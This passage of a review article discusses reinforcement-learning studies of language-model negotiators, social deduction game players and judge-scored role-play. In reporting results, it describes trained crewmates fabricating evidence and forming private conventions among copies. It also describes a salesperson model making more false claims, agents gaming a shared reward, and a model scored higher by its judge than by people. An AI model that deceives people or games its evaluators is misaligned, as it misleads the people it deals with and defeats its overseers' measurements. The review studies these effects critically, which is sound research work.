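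Whatever the cause, the average reward on the test products had risen from 0.013 to 0.766 by the end of training. The buyer reached a deal in 92% of conversations, up from 73%, and kept 84% of the surplus in those deals, up from 24%.

Part of the improvement came from obeying the rules. The untrained buyer bid above its budget in 10% of conversations, and the trained buyer in 0.1%. The deals themselves (the deal rate multiplied by the share kept) earned about 0.18 before training and 0.77 after. Penalties account for most of the remaining difference in reward. Roughly four-fifths of the gain therefore came from more and better deals, and one-fifth from fewer violations.

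### What extra reasoning added

Liu and colleagues gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which can write out private reasoning before each message. It scored 0.354 without reasoning and 0.402 with a high level of it, a gain of about 0.05. Training raised Qwen3-30B's score by about 0.75. The ratio between these gains means little because the two models had very different starting points, so it is more useful to look at what changed in each case.

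Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's deal rate from 84% to 92%, but its share of the surplus rose only from 43% to 44%. The deal rate of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, also rose, from 86% to 92%, while its share stayed at 33%. Reasoning helped an earlier version of Qwen3-30B more, by 0.21, but nearly all of that gain came from fewer bids above the budget. One model, gpt-oss-120b, scored lower with reasoning than without. So reasoning mostly helped these models follow the rules and reach agreement, while training got the buyer a better price.

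The reasoning models could write up to 4,000 tokens per message in the test, whereas the trained buyer had learned with a limit of 300, so a shortage of space to think doesn't explain this. The trained buyer's experience is a likelier explanation. The instructions told every buyer to pay as little as possible, but not how the result would be scored or how far the seller would lower its price. The trained buyer had tens of thousands of conversations in which to find out, all with the same seller it met in the test.

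### Sellers it had not met

The transfer tests remove some of that advantage. When Liu and colleagues replaced the seller with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning, the trained buyer earned 0.408 and reached a deal 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned 0.182 against the same seller and reached a deal 91% of the time.

The published table for this test also gives 0.408 as the trained buyer's share of the surplus, apparently counting failed negotiations as zero. The paper first defines the share over completed deals only, but a share of 0.408 with deals in 75% of conversations would produce a reward of only 0.31. Other rows also fit a share that includes failed negotiations. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning has a share of 0.130 and broke its budget in 0.8% of conversations, and its reward is exactly 0.130 minus 0.008, or 0.122. If so, the trained buyer kept an average of 54% of the surplus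 in completed deals (0.408 / 0.75), and GPT-5.4 kept 20%.

Three further tests used the original Qwen seller with an extra paragraph telling it to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. The table below compares the two buyers. The shares in its last four rows come from adding the budget penalties back to the reward and dividing by the deal rate, because the paper's own figures for these tests appear to mix the two definitions.

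| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Deals | Share per deal | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | Deals | Share per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used in training | 0.766 | 92% | 84% | 0.402 | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75% | 54% | 0.182 | 91% | 20% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 77% | 91% | 0.380 | 89% | 43% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 68% | 0.227 | 64% | 36% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | 32% | 0.026 | 7% | 39% |

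GPT-5.4's rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower rewards, 0.126 and −0.001, without explaining the difference. The trained buyer's rewards are higher than GPT-5.4's whichever set is used.

GPT-5.4 kept about the same share of the surplus from a begging seller as from a neutral one, which doesn't support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that general-purpose models give way to begging out of "artificial empathy". The trained buyer kept even more of the surplus when the seller begged, although it closed fewer deals.

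The trained buyer also earned more than GPT-5.4 against the unyielding seller, which was instructed to refuse, but here the advantage came from reaching a deal far more often. GPT-5.4 reached only about 17 deals in 256 attempts, though its share in those deals was no worse than the trained buyer's. The trained buyer may have learned a kind of persistence that works on stubborn sellers generally, or it may have learned what persuades this particular Qwen model. Testing it against an unyielding seller built on another model would help to tell these apart.

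### When reinforcement learning made a negotiator softer

Training on outcomes doesn't always produce a tougher negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, bargained with itself. The researchers then used GRPO to train them against GPT-4.1, assigning the role of buyer or seller at random. They tested the models before training and after each stage, in a total of 19,200 negotiations against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which wasn't used in training.

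Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, and reinforcement learning then reversed the gain. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share as a buyer rose from 22% to 41% after imitation, then fell to 20% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, it rose from 11% to 36%, then fell to 12%. Deal rates mostly fell after imitation and rose after reinforcement learning. When a deal was possible, the larger model, as a seller facing GPT-4.1, made one 97% of the time before imitation, 49% after it, and 99% after reinforcement learning.

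Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the two stages had competing objectives, with imitation teaching the models to hold out for good terms and reinforcement learning teaching them to close deals. They attribute the push to close to their reward. A deal may earn something for its price, while walking away earns nothing. Accepting a price worse than one's own limit also earns nothing, when it should be penalized, so the reward gives a model no incentive to walk away from a losing deal. The effect appeared in the smaller model when it was a seller facing o3-mini and no deal could benefit both sides. It sold at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

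Closing more deals was the right lesson for the larger model as a seller. After imitation, it closed 49% of its negotiations and kept at most 68% of the surplus, the highest figure for any price range, so it earned no more than 0.34 of the surplus per negotiation. Before any training, it had closed 97% and kept 39%, earning 0.38. The same lesson was wrong for the smaller model as a buyer. Imitation had also raised its deal rate, from 54% to 70%, so it was earning about 0.29. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 20% of the surplus and would have earned just 0.20 even by closing every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered this model's payoff as a buyer, though the training was meant to raise it.

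Earning zero for walking away can't be the whole cause, because the cologne buyer also earned zero for no deal and still became much tougher. Two other differences may matter more. The cologne buyer lost a full point for going over budget. Its reward also measured little besides price, whereas Bergemann and colleagues gave 1.5 of their 2.5 available points for well-formed commands and consistent offers. Variation in those scores could have obscured the differences in price. The studies also used different opponents, model sizes and starting points, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive.

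In the imitation stage, the models copied a stronger negotiator and received no reward for outcomes. The gains carried over to an opponent they had never faced, which bears on whether they internalized strategy. The gains were largest on the cheapest products, where there is little room for error. On these products, the smaller model, buying from o3-mini, kept 2% of the surplus before imitation and 32% after. Bergemann and colleagues infer that it had learned to scale its bids to the item's value, since remembered prices wouldn't have helped.

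### Choosing among several buyers

Bargaining with several buyers at once leaves more room for strategy. In the multi-buyer study, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B seller that faced three buyers and could send seven messages, at most three to any one buyer. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from the earlier study. One could pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80%, and the third 100–115%, in random order. Every buyer opened at 25–30% of the list price, so the opening bids didn't reveal their budgets. The seller's reward was its profit as a fraction of the profit at list price, capped at 1. Selling below cost carried the same penalty that the buyer had received for going over budget in the earlier study.

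The seller's average reward rose from −0.151 to 0.580 during training. GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, earned 0.123 with high reasoning and 0.046 without. The trained seller first learned to stop offering prices below its cost, which took about 12 steps. Up to step 30, it learned to close more deals while talking to fewer buyers. After that, its prices and its choice of buyer improved together. By the end, 99.5% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted nearly every buyer but made only 38% of its sales to the one with the largest budget.

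Liu and colleagues attribute this accuracy to diagnostic probing, meaning messages that draw out information about a buyer's budget. A much simpler rule, asking every buyer for the list price and waiting, would give the same result. Their example is a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The trained seller kept 70% of the available profit on average, which for the caddy means a price of about $30. The second-richest buyer could never pay more than $28, so a seller that holds out for $30 will sell to the richest buyer or to nobody, without having to work out who that is. In the transcript, the seller quoted $34.99 to all three buyers and sold to the one whose bids climbed to $32.50.

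Holding out was also safe in training, because every market contained a buyer who could afford the list price. A second test removed that guarantee. It had five buyers and nine messages, with each buyer's budget drawn at random from 40% to 115% of the list price. The buyers chose their own opening bids and came from three checkpoints of the same earlier training run, including one the seller had already faced. The trained seller's advantage was smaller in this test, but it still earned 0.540, compared with 0.400 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning.

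The second test also supports the simpler explanation of how the seller chose its buyer. Its sales to the richest buyer fell from 99.5% to 71%. GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69% while talking to an average of 1.1 buyers, because the richest buyer now made the highest opening bid 64% of the time. The trained seller's advantage was price. It kept 77% of the available profit on each sale, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but it failed to sell in 29% of markets, compared with 5%. Each buyer has a one-in-five chance of being able to pay the list price, so about a third of these markets (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) contain nobody who can. The similarity between 29% and 33% may be a coincidence, because the seller sometimes accepted less than the list price, but we would expect it if the seller had learned to wait for a rich buyer and didn't always notice when there wasn't one.

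A follow-up study, *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), makes this shortcut harder to use. It gives the seller three similar products and three buyers, and draws each buyer's valuation of each product separately. No buyer is reliably the one willing to pay most, and the most profitable plan may be to sell a product to someone other than the buyer who values it most. The reward depends only on the final profit, yet the trained seller got better at matching products to buyers, and it equalled or beat models with around a trillion parameters.

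Their sample transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether a seller reasoned its way to a good match. The seller sold a video recorder to the first buyer for $140 before talking to anyone else. In its private note, it gave as one reason that this might be the only buyer interested in the recorder. In fact, the second buyer valued it at $193. The sale was still right, because the second buyer was worth more as a customer for a more expensive recorder, but the seller hadn't yet asked anything that would have revealed this.

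### How much a habit of opening low would explain

Liu and colleagues write that their buyer "internalizes strategic discipline within its core policy" and so needs no external modules, unlike systems that leave the offers to a separate program, as some negotiating agents did long before current models. They are right in the narrow sense that the buyer does well without such modules. But they didn't add a price calculator to the trained buyer to see whether planning could still improve it. They also didn't give one to GPT-5.4, which would have shown how much of the trained buyer's advantage a simple pricing rule could reproduce.

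A simple rule, such as opening with a low offer, could plausibly reproduce a lot of it. Suppose the cologne seller always asks for $60 first and the two sides settle halfway between their opening offers. A buyer who opens at $50 pays $55 and keeps 3% of the surplus, while one who opens at $10 pays $35 and keeps 64%. The second buyer keeps more only because of the lower opening offer, without showing any skill during the conversation.

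Even the opening line may reflect little strategy. Every buyer's instructions include a sample message in which someone buying an apple mentions a tight budget and asks to pay $10. The trained buyer began bargaining for cologne with nearly the same words and the same $10. This is only one transcript, but it suggests that training may have made the buyer more likely to use a ready-made phrase that happened to work.

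The deadlock between steps 12 and 20 is the best evidence that the buyer learned something more. It was already opening very low then, but it was losing deals. When its openings fell again after step 30, it still made deals. How it handled refusals must have changed, perhaps in the size or timing of its concessions or in its wording. That could still be a longer habit of opening low, raising the bid in modest steps and calling the last bid final.

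Bergemann and colleagues' tournament among five commercial and open models, none given extra training, also suggests that the moves after the opening offer matter. Over 15,000 negotiations, OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller it opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. As a buyer it made unremarkable opening offers, but it conceded more slowly than any other model and kept the largest share, 47%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and kept 24%. All five had the same written advice to open aggressively and make shrinking concessions, so advice alone evidently doesn't produce the behavior. Training may help by making a model reliably do what it could already describe.

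In the transfer results, the cologne buyer's habit also worked on GPT-5.4, so it isn't tied to one seller, but this doesn't show that the buyer adjusts to the seller it has. The table broadly matches what a fixed schedule of bids would produce, which is good prices from soft sellers, worse prices from firm ones, and more failures when the seller's limit was above the buyer's last bid.

The trained buyer's extra failures against GPT-5.4 lowered its reward only slightly. Any deal within the budget would have earned at least as much as no deal, but if the buyer had matched GPT-5.4's deal rate by settling the additional cases at a 20% share, its reward would have risen only from 0.41 to about 0.44. An adaptable buyer might reasonably have held firm too, so the failures don't prove rigidity, and the final prices don't show whether the buyer responds to the seller or follows a schedule. To find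 out, an experimenter would have to change what the seller reveals early on and see whether the buyer's next bid changes too.

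## Self-play experiments, where the partner learns too

The cologne buyer trained against a fixed seller, so it had little more to learn once it had found the seller's lowest price. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it improves whenever the learner does. Developers don't have to find a good opponent or decide when to make it stronger. But the two copies can drift together, and a rising score may only mean that they have adapted to each other.

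### What self-play can guarantee

Self-play has its strongest theoretical support in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. These games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change. *Student of Games* (2021) describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence", because it doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Exploitability measures how much worse a strategy does on average than equilibrium play when each faces the best possible response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point at stake in each round, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent can always play paper. Choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

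Self-play doesn't automatically reach an equilibrium. If each new version learns only to beat the previous one, a player that favors rock is replaced by one that favors paper, then scissors, then rock again. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), if such a sequence settles, it has reached an equilibrium, but it may never settle, even in games with no hidden information. A common remedy is to train each new version against a mixture of past versions, which makes it harder to specialize against any one of them.

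The guarantee also fails with more than two players. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) explains that an equilibrium strategy may do badly against new players, even if they play equilibrium strategies of their own. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) examines two simple multiplayer games in which no version of self-play could reliably secure an equal share of the winnings in the worst case.

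Self-play has a different problem when the players share interests. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and win a point if they choose the same one. Copies that train together might settle on the seventh lever and win every time, but they would never win with a player from a separate training run that had settled on the third. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) discusses a lever game of this kind, and robots that avoid collisions by swerving to an agreed side.

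*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed shuffling such interchangeable labels during training, so that no copy can count on "the seventh lever" meaning the same thing to its partner. If one lever looks different from the rest, both players learn to choose it, even if its prize is slightly smaller. The method also improved scores between separately trained players in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents signaled to each other by putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and with unfamiliar partners they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Shuffling helped in most kitchens, but scores stayed far below those between familiar partners.

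Language models start with an advantage here because they already speak a language that outsiders understand, though they can lose this advantage in training. Most conversations combine conflict with shared interests. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price but both want a deal. Players in a team game try to deceive the other side while cooperating with their own. Conversational self-play can therefore produce both strategies that a clever opponent could exploit and conventions that a new teammate wouldn't understand.

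### Early negotiators and their frozen copies

Early research on negotiation used the term self-play for something closer to training against a fixed opponent. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the standard procedure on Deal or No Deal, a task in which two players divide books, hats and balls, and each player has their own private values for the items. A small network first learned to imitate human negotiations. One copy was then trained to score points by negotiating with a second copy, which stayed fixed. Nearly 80% of the human negotiations had ended in agreement, so the fixed copy tended to agree to almost anything, and the learner never needed to compromise. In one transcript the learner took 8 points out of 10, and its partner accepted a share worth nothing.

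When two of these learners met, they repeated their demands and got stuck. Chawla and colleagues then trained a new agent against one of the stubborn ones. The new agent was still rewarded only for its own points, but it earned zero if the two failed to agree, and it learned to make concessions. People walked away from about 10% of their negotiations with this agent, compared with 20% for the original. So a firmer partner improved the negotiator without any change in the reward. That partner was also frozen, and attempts to let the partner vary made training unstable.

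### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang and colleagues train all the parties at once. They tested this on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know each other, but the villagers don't know anyone else's role, although some have special powers. After each round of discussion, the players vote to eliminate someone. The werewolves win if there are at least as many of them as villagers at the end. A single Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters played every role.

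Each player on the winning side earned 1, and each player on the losing side earned 0. Winners that left the game early earned 0.75. The lower reward gives players a reason to survive, but it can put their interests in conflict with their team's. Suppose a werewolf could raise its team's chance of winning from 60% to 75% by drawing suspicion onto itself and leaving the game. Its expected reward would fall from 0.60 to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A sacrifice increases the player's expected reward only if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than a third of its original value.

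The werewolf side's win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when it used the trained model. The villagers were probably untrained, because the evaluation followed the same plan as the researchers' other experiment, in which the trained model faced the untrained one. If so, the werewolves had become better at deceiving the model they started from, but we don't know how they would do against villagers that had also learned. Jiang and colleagues give no matching win rate for trained villagers. The model also learned to imitate games by human experts before self-play began, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

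Werewolves that survived to the end concealed their identity in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. They also manipulated votes more often (43% against 26%) and supported fellow werewolves more often (41% against 32%). Surviving villagers were also better at protecting players with special powers (32% against 14%) and recognizing deception (51% against 34%).

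These figures compare survivors with eliminated players, not the model before and after training. The untrained model might show the same differences, so the figures don't show that training caused the behaviors. Survival may also explain some of the behavior, since a werewolf that nobody suspects can more easily keep up a false identity and steer the vote. Measuring these behaviors in the untrained model would show whether training increased them.

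### Bad turns in winning games

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this training rewards poor utterances when the episode ends well. Werewolf makes this worse because one side always wins, however badly everybody plays. If all the copies start repeating the game's instructions, some of them still earn a reward of 1. Repeating the instructions wins about as often as it loses, so the outcome doesn't discourage it. The trained models did repeat instructions and other players' remarks, and they mixed several languages together.

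The researchers used three safeguards. They first trained the model to imitate good conversations, which gave it a sensible starting point. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each utterance was natural for a player, showed at least some reasoning, followed the required format, and avoided common kinds of nonsense. A turn that failed the check received a turn-level reward of zero, even if the game ended in a win. Finally, they stopped training when too many turns failed the check or when the model's choices kept becoming more random. They report that without these measures, training "fails easily" and produces little of value.

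That makes it hard to accept the paper's broader conclusion that rich social intelligence can emerge without human supervision. In Werewolf, human experts supplied the starting examples. The final reward depended on winning, but GPT-5 determined which kinds of play could earn credit for a win.

A model can also stop learning from self-play while its conversations still look normal. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three competitive language games, including one about trading resources. In the trading game, the training reward and the length of games rose as expected, but the win rate against a fixed outside opponent, a Gemini 2.0 model, collapsed. Nearly every match between copies of the model had come to end the same way, so the advantages were close to zero.

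Their remedy tracks a fast and a slow running average of the reward. When the two averages agree and outcomes hardly vary, the program reduces the credit for the common outcome and increases it for rare ones. With the smaller of two models, this raised the average win rate in the trading game to 32.4%, compared with 20.7% for the best rival method. Most of the advantage disappeared in a harder version of the game that the model hadn't trained on, where it won 15.4% of games and a model trained with ordinary GRPO won 14.5%.

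### Compromise in front of a judge

Jiang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Sotopia, a collection of role-played encounters between two characters, each with a goal, a background and a secret. GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, including goal completion, believability and the effect on the relationship, and the combined score was the reward.

The self-play model and the model from *SOTOPIA-RL*, which was trained on a score for each utterance, each held 100 conversations with the untrained one. The self-play model outperformed the *SOTOPIA-RL* model on every criterion shown. Its lead was moderate on the criteria used as rewards and larger on five new ones, such as persuasion, empathy and seeking compromise. The evaluator, GPT-5-Chat, is closely related to the model that supplied the rewards, so some of the gain may come from learning to give responses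 that GPT-5 models score highly. The new criteria don't remove this concern, because the same evaluator scored them.

The researchers emphasize that the model learned to compromise even though the characters' goals conflict, but the reward could explain this. Both characters can score well for being believable, following social rules and improving the relationship, so a friendly compromise can raise both totals. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises a friend a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. The episode ends before then, so the model never has to keep the promise.

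### Crewmates that stopped talking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a convention that works only among copies of the same model. The researchers built a simplified version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates move between rooms completing tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect.

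The researchers added two training signals to the reward for winning. One taught crewmates to listen, by having them predict the imposter after each message and correcting them with the true answer. The other taught them to speak, using the reward

r = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real imposter. If three crewmates each give the imposter a probability of 0.3, B is 0.9. If a message moves them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, B becomes 1.2 and the speaker earns 0.3. This process reward is cheap in self-play because the program can read each listener's probabilities directly, which it couldn't do with a person.

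In the standard version of the game, crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won twice as often as crewmates trained by reinforcement learning alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal, and the speaking reward added little. When trained mainly on wins, a model that had already learned to identify imposters soon forgot how and became equally likely to vote for any player.

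When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on producing blank lines during the discussion, so only the imposter spoke, and they voted it out. In other runs they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These conventions won nearly every game in the first round of training, but an imposter that knew about them could do the same, and a crewmate from outside the group would look guilty for talking. The researchers fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate so it couldn't learn the convention.

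They also measured how easily an opponent could exploit the learned strategy, by repeatedly training new imposters to beat the crewmates and new crewmates to beat the imposters. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate against imposters trained specifically to beat them settled between 51% and 56%. This is much better evidence of a sound strategy than a high win rate against an opponent that isn't learning, but it doesn't show that the discussion was honest. Crewmates often made up evidence to get the real imposter ejected, and the speaking reward didn't discourage this, because it rewarded moving listeners toward the right answer whether or not the argument was true.

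The silent crewmates are a reason to be cautious about the results in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026). Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying hidden roles and influencing votes. That side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to 95% in the nine-player game. The other side wasn't learning, so these gains could reflect real deduction, a private convention, or both. Testing the players against opponents that adapt, or with a teammate from another training run, would help distinguish these explanations.

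Zhang and colleagues also trained a single player, rewarded only for winning, in games where the other players were fixed models. In Werewolf, its success rate peaked near 88% and ended near 38%. Jiang and colleagues succeeded with a similar reward and self-play, but the comparison doesn't show that self-play made the difference. They also used human examples and a filter on every turn, and a lone player's reward is noisier than a team's because a lone player has less influence on the result.

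Training on wins alone did work for one role in Avalon, another game of hidden identities. The Assassin, which can win at the end by correctly guessing which opponent is Merlin, improved steadily. Its discussion messages became shorter, often just brief agreement, and it saved its effort for the guess. The final reward was informative because so much of the result depended on that one decision.

### From small games to group problem-solving

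Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether self-play teaches something more general about dealing with others. In *MARSHAL*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a small version of Hanabi. The model improved on larger games it hadn't practiced, by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em (another form of poker) and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi.

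They then put the model, with no further training, into two existing systems in which several language models work on a problem together. Across seven sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions, the average score rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in the system based on debate, and from 79.1% to 82.2% in the collaborative one. The model also improved when working alone, from 60.7% to 62.8%, so part of the gain probably comes from better general reasoning. The largest gain, ten percentage points on a mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

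Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games taught the model to debate and cooperative games taught it to collaborate. But in the collaborative system, a model trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, had the same average score (81.5%) as one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game. Their analysis of failed debates on science questions is better evidence that the model learned a social skill. Failures of coordination, such as ignoring another model's contribution, fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and similar faults fell by about 7%. None of the training games involved persuading anyone, so we can conclude little about persuasion from this result.

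The same study compares self-play with training against a fixed expert. The model trained against the expert did better on tic-tac-toe, scoring 88 when it moved first, compared with 75 for self-play, but much worse on the harder version of Hanabi, scoring 12 compared with 30. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the opponent and game, but it could also mean that the model no longer produced legal moves in the other games.

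### Two models that learn together

When one model plays every role, an update that makes it a better seller also changes the buyer. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two separate models against each other. The two share conversations, but each has its own reward and updates. In 70% of cases both face the current version of their partner, and in the rest one of them faces an older version, which should discourage cycling.

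Their main task was selling cars by telephone, and a call succeeded if the customer agreed to further contact on the messaging service WeChat. The salesperson was rewarded mostly for the outcome of the call, and the customer was rewarded for behaving realistically. For the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, each of whom received three calls. With the larger of two model sizes, the jointly trained salesperson succeeded at least once with 89.6% of customers, compared with 84.6% for the best salesperson trained against a fixed customer. The published figures imply success rates of about 59% and 53% for individual calls.

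When the two models shared one reward instead of having separate ones, the share of customers won at least once fell to 38.0%, because the salesperson and the customer developed habits that raised their joint score without producing real sales. Without the older partners and the slower updates for the customer, training broke down after about 25 steps and the salesperson fell back on repetitive scripts. After joint training, the salesperson made false claims at a rate of 8.5%, up from 2.5% after imitation alone. The rate was 9.9% for the best salesperson with a fixed customer.

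They also trained negotiators on Deal or No Deal, the task that Chawla and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of the larger models' negotiations that ended in agreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are much stronger general-purpose models.

| Negotiator | With training partner | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With GLM-5.2 | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against fixed Qwen | 89.7 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 56.3 |
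| Trained against fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 46.2 |
| Jointly trained, agent 0 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 94.8 | 71.9 |
| Jointly trained, agent 1 | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 70.6 |

Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed partner teaches a model to exploit that partner's habits. This fits the negotiator trained against Qwen, whose agreement rate fell sharply with DeepSeek. It doesn't fit the one trained against DeepSeek, which did slightly better with GLM-5.2, a model it had never trained with, than with DeepSeek. When that negotiator faced a copy of itself, it failed in a way that looks more like the deadlock between Chawla and colleagues' stubborn negotiators. A firm bargainer can do well with flexible partners and still fail to reach agreement with another firm bargainer.

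The jointly trained agents had developed habits of their own. They reached agreement about 26 percentage points less often with their own copies than with each other. When they reached a deal with each other, one received 81% of the value it placed on all the items and the other 56%. They may have settled on an unequal division in which one gives way, which would be hard for two copies of the same agent to reproduce. But these habits didn't stop them from reaching deals with the general-purpose models. With failed negotiations counted as zero, they earned 56% and 63% of their maximum value against GLM-5.2, compared with 52% for the negotiator trained against DeepSeek.

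So training with a fixed partner can teach a skill that works with unfamiliar partners. Liu and colleagues' cologne buyer, which had practiced with only one seller, also did better than GPT-5.4 against a seller it had never met. The quality of the partner seems to matter a great deal, since Chawla and colleagues' agreeable partner taught stubbornness and their stubborn one taught compromise. Variety alone isn't enough either. A salesperson trained against three fixed customer models in rotation won over only 64.2% of customers at least once, fewer than one trained against a single fixed model.

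A partner that learns may help because it becomes stronger, or because it keeps changing, which keeps the policy from settling into one routine. Training a new salesperson against the final, frozen version of the jointly trained customer would distinguish between these explanations. If the new salesperson did as well with unfamiliar customers as the jointly trained one, a strong partner would be enough, and developers could avoid the instability of training both sides at once.

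## Experiments in open-ended social situations scored by a judge model

Werewolf and Deal or No Deal end in a result that a program can determine. Most conversations have no such result, and individual remarks are even harder to score, because a kind, sensible remark may come just before a refusal that nothing could have prevented.

Researchers have used three substitutes for a fixed scoring rule. In the simplest, a judge model scores how close a character came to its goal. Some studies have the judge give several scores, including one for the characters' relationship, so that a model gains less from getting its way by bullying. Others ask the simulated person how they feel.

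### Two characters with hidden goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the social encounters that most of this research uses. Jiang and colleagues also trained a self-play model in them. In one encounter, two friends have only one blanket. Neither character can see the other's goal. How much they can see of each other's profiles depends on their relationship. Friends see everything except the secrets, but strangers see nothing. On each turn a character can speak, gesture, take a physical action, stay silent or leave. There are 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and an episode lasts at most 20 turns.

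The original judge was GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues compared its seven scores with human ratings of the same conversations. The correlations below are for characters played by language models.

| What the judge scores | Range | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
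| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Obeying social norms and laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

The overall score is the average of the seven scores, so it can't exceed 40/7, or about 5.7. GPT-4 was most reliable when scoring the goal, which is why most training uses that score. It was least reliable on secrets and among the least reliable on norms, and it was often more lenient than people on both. Those two scores should be low when a model achieves its goal by behaving badly.

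Zhou and colleagues also picked the 20 tasks hardest for GPT-4, where a task is a scenario with a particular pair of characters. Later studies count 14 hard scenarios, possibly because some of the 20 tasks share a scenario. People reached their goals more fully than GPT-4 did on these tasks. They scored 5.95 with GPT-4 as their partner, while GPT-4 scored 4.85 with a human partner. In one bargaining task, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its target price of $454, much as the untrained cologne buyer opened close to its limit, while a human buyer opened at $400. People also used about 17 words per turn, compared with GPT-4's 46.

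### When the judge's score becomes the target

A judge model's scores may match human ratings for ordinary models but diverge from them once a model has trained on those scores. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this in *SOTOPIA-π*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4. They then trained it further on its conversations with itself that GPT-4 rated highly for goal completion.

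On the hard scenarios, the trained model scored 0.18 points below GPT-4 for reaching its goals when GPT-4 was the judge (5.71 against 5.89), but 0.96 points below when people were (4.29 against 5.25). The judge's overestimate of the trained model grew as training went on. Human raters still scored the trained model about two points higher than the original Mistral model for believability, and nearly as much higher for its effect on the relationship.

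### Crediting remarks with hindsight

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, the judge model that divides the credit after each episode is GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues had it rate every utterance in conversations that it had held with itself in 100 scenarios. The program turns each rating into a share between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = G × share

where G is the final goal score out of 10. An utterance with a share of two-thirds earns 6 in a conversation that scored 9, but only 2 in one that scored 3. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so two important remarks can each earn the full score. Yu and colleagues calculate similar rewards for the relationship and for knowledge gained, put all three on one scale and average them.

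GPT-4o assigns these labels after seeing how the conversation turned out, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict each label from the conversation up to that point. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues. At each point in a conversation, it wrote 16 possible replies, and GRPO made the replies with the highest predicted rewards more likely. These single-turn updates don't simulate the partner's answer, so any foresight the policy gains from them must come from the reward model's predictions of which remarks GPT-4o would credit in hindsight.

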